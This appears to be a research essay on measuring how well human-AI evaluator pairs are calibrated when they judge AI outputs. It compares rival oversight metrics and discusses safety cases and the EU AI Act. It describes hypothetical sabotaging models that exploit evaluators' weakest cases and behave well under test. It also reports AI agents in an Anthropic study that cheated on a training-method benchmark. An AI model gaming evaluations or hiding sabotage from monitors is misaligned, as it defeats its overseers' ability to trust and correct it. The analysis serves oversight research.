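On the easier set, 94% of the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted were right. Someone who relied on that figure for the harder set would have been almost 80 points overconfident. Part of the drop came from Sonnet being wrong much more often. Even if Haiku had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, only about 51% of the accepted answers would have been right. The rest of the drop came from Haiku losing its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. With another pairing, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acceptance remained a useful signal on the harder set, so the failure isn't inevitable.

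### Checks that work without an answer key

Developers can detect some failures even when they don't know the answers. Two human-AI pairs, with different evaluators and different assistants, could judge the same outputs as sound or faulty. Wherever they disagree, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 10% of the outputs that both judged with 97% confidence, their error rates on those outputs must average at least 5%, so they are overconfident by at least 2 percentage points on average.

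Agreement would prove much less, because both pairs might make the same mistakes. Tests of this kind can show that calibration is bad but not that it is good. Afrin and Shihab's statistical test has the same limitation, and it also needs known answers. In simulations with 1,024 known answers in each domain, it detected only 13% of the corrections that were off by more than 10 points.

Some answers also become known later, when a forecast comes due or a program fails after months in use. A developer should record the pair's confidence in every real verdict and score it once the answer is known, since 16 answers were enough to improve the AI judges' ratings considerably. But a subtle error in a research plan might never be found, and a deliberately hidden fault is less likely to be found than an accidental one.

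It would also help to measure calibration on a series of tasks with known answers, each further beyond the evaluators' own ability. If the pair became steadily more overconfident along the series, we would have reason to distrust its high confidence on tasks beyond the series. If calibration held, extrapolating to those tasks would be more plausible, though the Haiku simulations show that it can fail suddenly.

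### Rare and deliberate harm

A pair can be well calibrated on average and still accept the few faulty outputs that matter. If a pair accepts 10,000 outputs with 99% confidence and 100 of them are faulty, it is perfectly calibrated. Replacing five of the sound outputs with deliberate sabotage raises the error rate from 1% to 1.05%, which makes the pair overconfident by 0.05 percentage points. Reliably detecting a change that small would take more than 600,000 acceptances each from before and after the sabotage.

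A larger sample wouldn't necessarily help, because a sabotaging model would pick the cases where evaluators are weakest and might behave perfectly whenever it detected signs of a test. Even if it misbehaved at the same rate during testing, in five of every 10,000 cases, a sample of 3,000 would have about a one in five chance of containing none of them.

Whether this ruins the measure depends on how much damage a few errors can do. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each run. They assume that every error the agent makes does as much harm as possible, and then ask how many errors it would need to sabotage the research. If a run has 2,000 actions and the error rate is 0.5%, the company should expect about ten bad actions. It can tolerate that if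 sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes three.

An average error rate is therefore useful evidence where a few mistakes can't cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues don't expect this to be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. For those, developers would have to plant deliberate attacks of each serious kind, such as hidden backdoors or faked data, and report how many the pair caught. That figure would still cover only attacks that someone had thought of.

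### When the model learns to win the pair's approval

Training a model on the pair's verdicts can make the measurement obsolete. Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval made small models more convincing without making them more correct. A pair whose 95% confidence was accurate before such training could be overconfident after it. The developer would have to measure again, with evaluators and assistants that played no part in the training. Choosing between versions of a model by how well the pair scores on them creates a milder form of the same problem.

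A model could also shift people's confidence by being persuasive in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat, and rated it again. AI models moved people 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

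Much of the AI models' advantage seems to come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A model restricted to human message lengths and typing speeds made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their feeling that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

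Hackenburg and colleagues measured political attitudes and donations, not confidence that an answer is correct. An evaluator who can run the code or look up a source is better protected against persuasion than someone chatting about immigration policy. Still, a dense list of reasons for approving an output might raise an evaluator's confidence whether or not the reasons are true, as longer explanations did in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. Most of the persuasive effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but an evaluator who approves an output the same day does so before the effect has had time to fade.

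A developer could test whether the assistant's comments persuade evaluators without informing them by randomly giving evaluators either the full comments or a version cut to a few sentences. If the full version raises confidence in faulty outputs as much as in sound ones, shortening the comments would lose little useful information and might improve calibration.

### Other ways to measure oversight

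The pair's calibration has at least three rivals, and each has an advantage over it.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how strongly a method rewards an AI for telling the truth. Let $p_T$ be the probability that the judge gives the AI's answer when the AI argues for the true one, and $p_F$ the probability when it argues for a false one. The agent score difference is

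$$\text{ASD} = \ln p_T - \ln p_F$$

If the judge gives a truthful AI's answer 80% and a lying AI's answer 60%, the score is the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities, 0.29. A positive score means that the AI earns more confidence by telling the truth than by lying. How often the AI lies affects the pair's calibration but not this score. If the AI were truthful 95% of the time, this judge would have 79% confidence on average and be 16 points underconfident. If it lied half the time, the same judge would be 20 points overconfident.

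The agent score difference is the better guide to how a method will shape a model in training, because the model's present honesty can't inflate it, while calibration is the better guide to whether to act on today's verdicts. Both measures require questions with known answers. The agent score difference also requires an AI that can lie convincingly on request, and Sudhir and colleagues caution that their results depend on current models imitating dishonest ones reasonably well. Their demonstration used 100 school mathematics questions and an AI judge.

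Another measure, performance gap recovered, applies when a weak model trains a stronger one:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model's best possible score} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80%. If training by the teacher gets the strong model to 75%, the training has recovered 0.75 of the gap. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap after a week of refining existing methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

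This measure is easy to compute with an answer key, and it directly rewards better training methods, which calibration doesn't. But it can't show whether a supervisor knows how well the training went. A teacher without an answer key couldn't distinguish a result of 0.97 from one of 0.23. The experiments used a small model as the teacher in place of people, so there was no human confidence to measure. The agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems.

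Some of the agents tried to cheat. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. Any score that AI systems help to maximise, including the pair's calibration, would have the same problem.

The third rival doesn't need an answer key at all. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks that a false claim would probably fail. If a check lets a false claim through with probability at most $q$ when the person does it properly, and the person does it properly with probability at least $c$, then a false claim passes with probability at most

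$$\bar{q} = 1 - c\,(1 - q)$$

A person can check a large matrix multiplication without knowing the right product. A well-known random test exposes a wrong result at least half of the time, so $q$ is 0.5. If the person carries out the test correctly 99% of the time, a wrong result passes one test with probability at most 50.5%, and five in a row with probability at most 3.3%. The bound holds for each claim separately, whatever answers the AI chooses, so it also covers a rare act of sabotage that could go unnoticed in an average over many claims.

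Such checks can be hard to find. If a conference schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements, a random check has a 1% chance of testing that requirement. A person who does 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 random checks to limit the risk of accepting such a schedule to 5%. For a research plan, or a question about how a program behaves on every possible input, there may be no suitable check.

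The reliability $c$ also has to hold in every situation the AI could create, including one where it presents accurate information confusingly. The paper notes that a success rate averaged over people, rounds or tasks is no evidence for this. The same objection applies to the pair's calibration, which is also such an average. However, researchers have measured calibration with real evaluators on messy tasks, while nobody has yet tested these bounds with people. Good random checks are stronger evidence where a task has them, but most work that people now hand to AI doesn't.

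### Where the figure could appear

The measure could serve as evidence in a safety case. Buhl and colleagues sketch one that relies on four claims: the AI has learned to do well in debates, doing well requires mostly correct answers, its error rate won't grow in use, and the company can tolerate the errors that remain. The second claim needs evidence about human judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out over training, but systematic ones would teach the model to exploit them. A single calibration score would be too coarse to separate the two, so the developer would need to show, for each kind of claim, whether judges tend to err in the same direction.

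Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where people can check the verdicts, and acknowledge that the results may not carry over to subjects where people can't. They also leave open how low the systematic error would need to be. Their safety case is hypothetical, so it contains no measured figures, and they say the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

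A figure in a safety case would also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because they tend to justify a finished system, while older safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A safety case that relied on the pair would therefore need a schedule for repeating the test.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often that bias affects their decisions. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since repeated warnings didn't stop the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind study from following wrong verdicts.

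These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Systems that follow a published standard count as complying with the corresponding rules, so a standard on human oversight would be a practical place to specify a test of the human-AI pair.

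Lee comes closest to asking for the figure, in a March 2026 proposal for onboarding metrics. The metrics include the calibration gap, "accept-on-wrong" (agreeing with the AI when it is wrong) and "changed-to-wrong" (abandoning a right answer after seeing the AI's). Lee would compute them from records of real decisions instead of surveys about trust, and would track them as people gain experience. The paper reports no measurements of its own.

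The modest version of the proposal would fit most easily into system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. An entry might report that 100 professional programmers, using a named version of the assistant, reviewed 5,000 of the model's real outputs and accepted 3,000 with at least 95% confidence. It might add that experts later found 21 of those 3,000 faulty, or 0.7%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.1%. It might also report that the programmers confidently accepted 34 of 120 planted faults, when they would have accepted all 120 by simply deferring. A reader could see how the pair performed on that kind of code, and that the entry contains no evidence about work the experts couldn't check.
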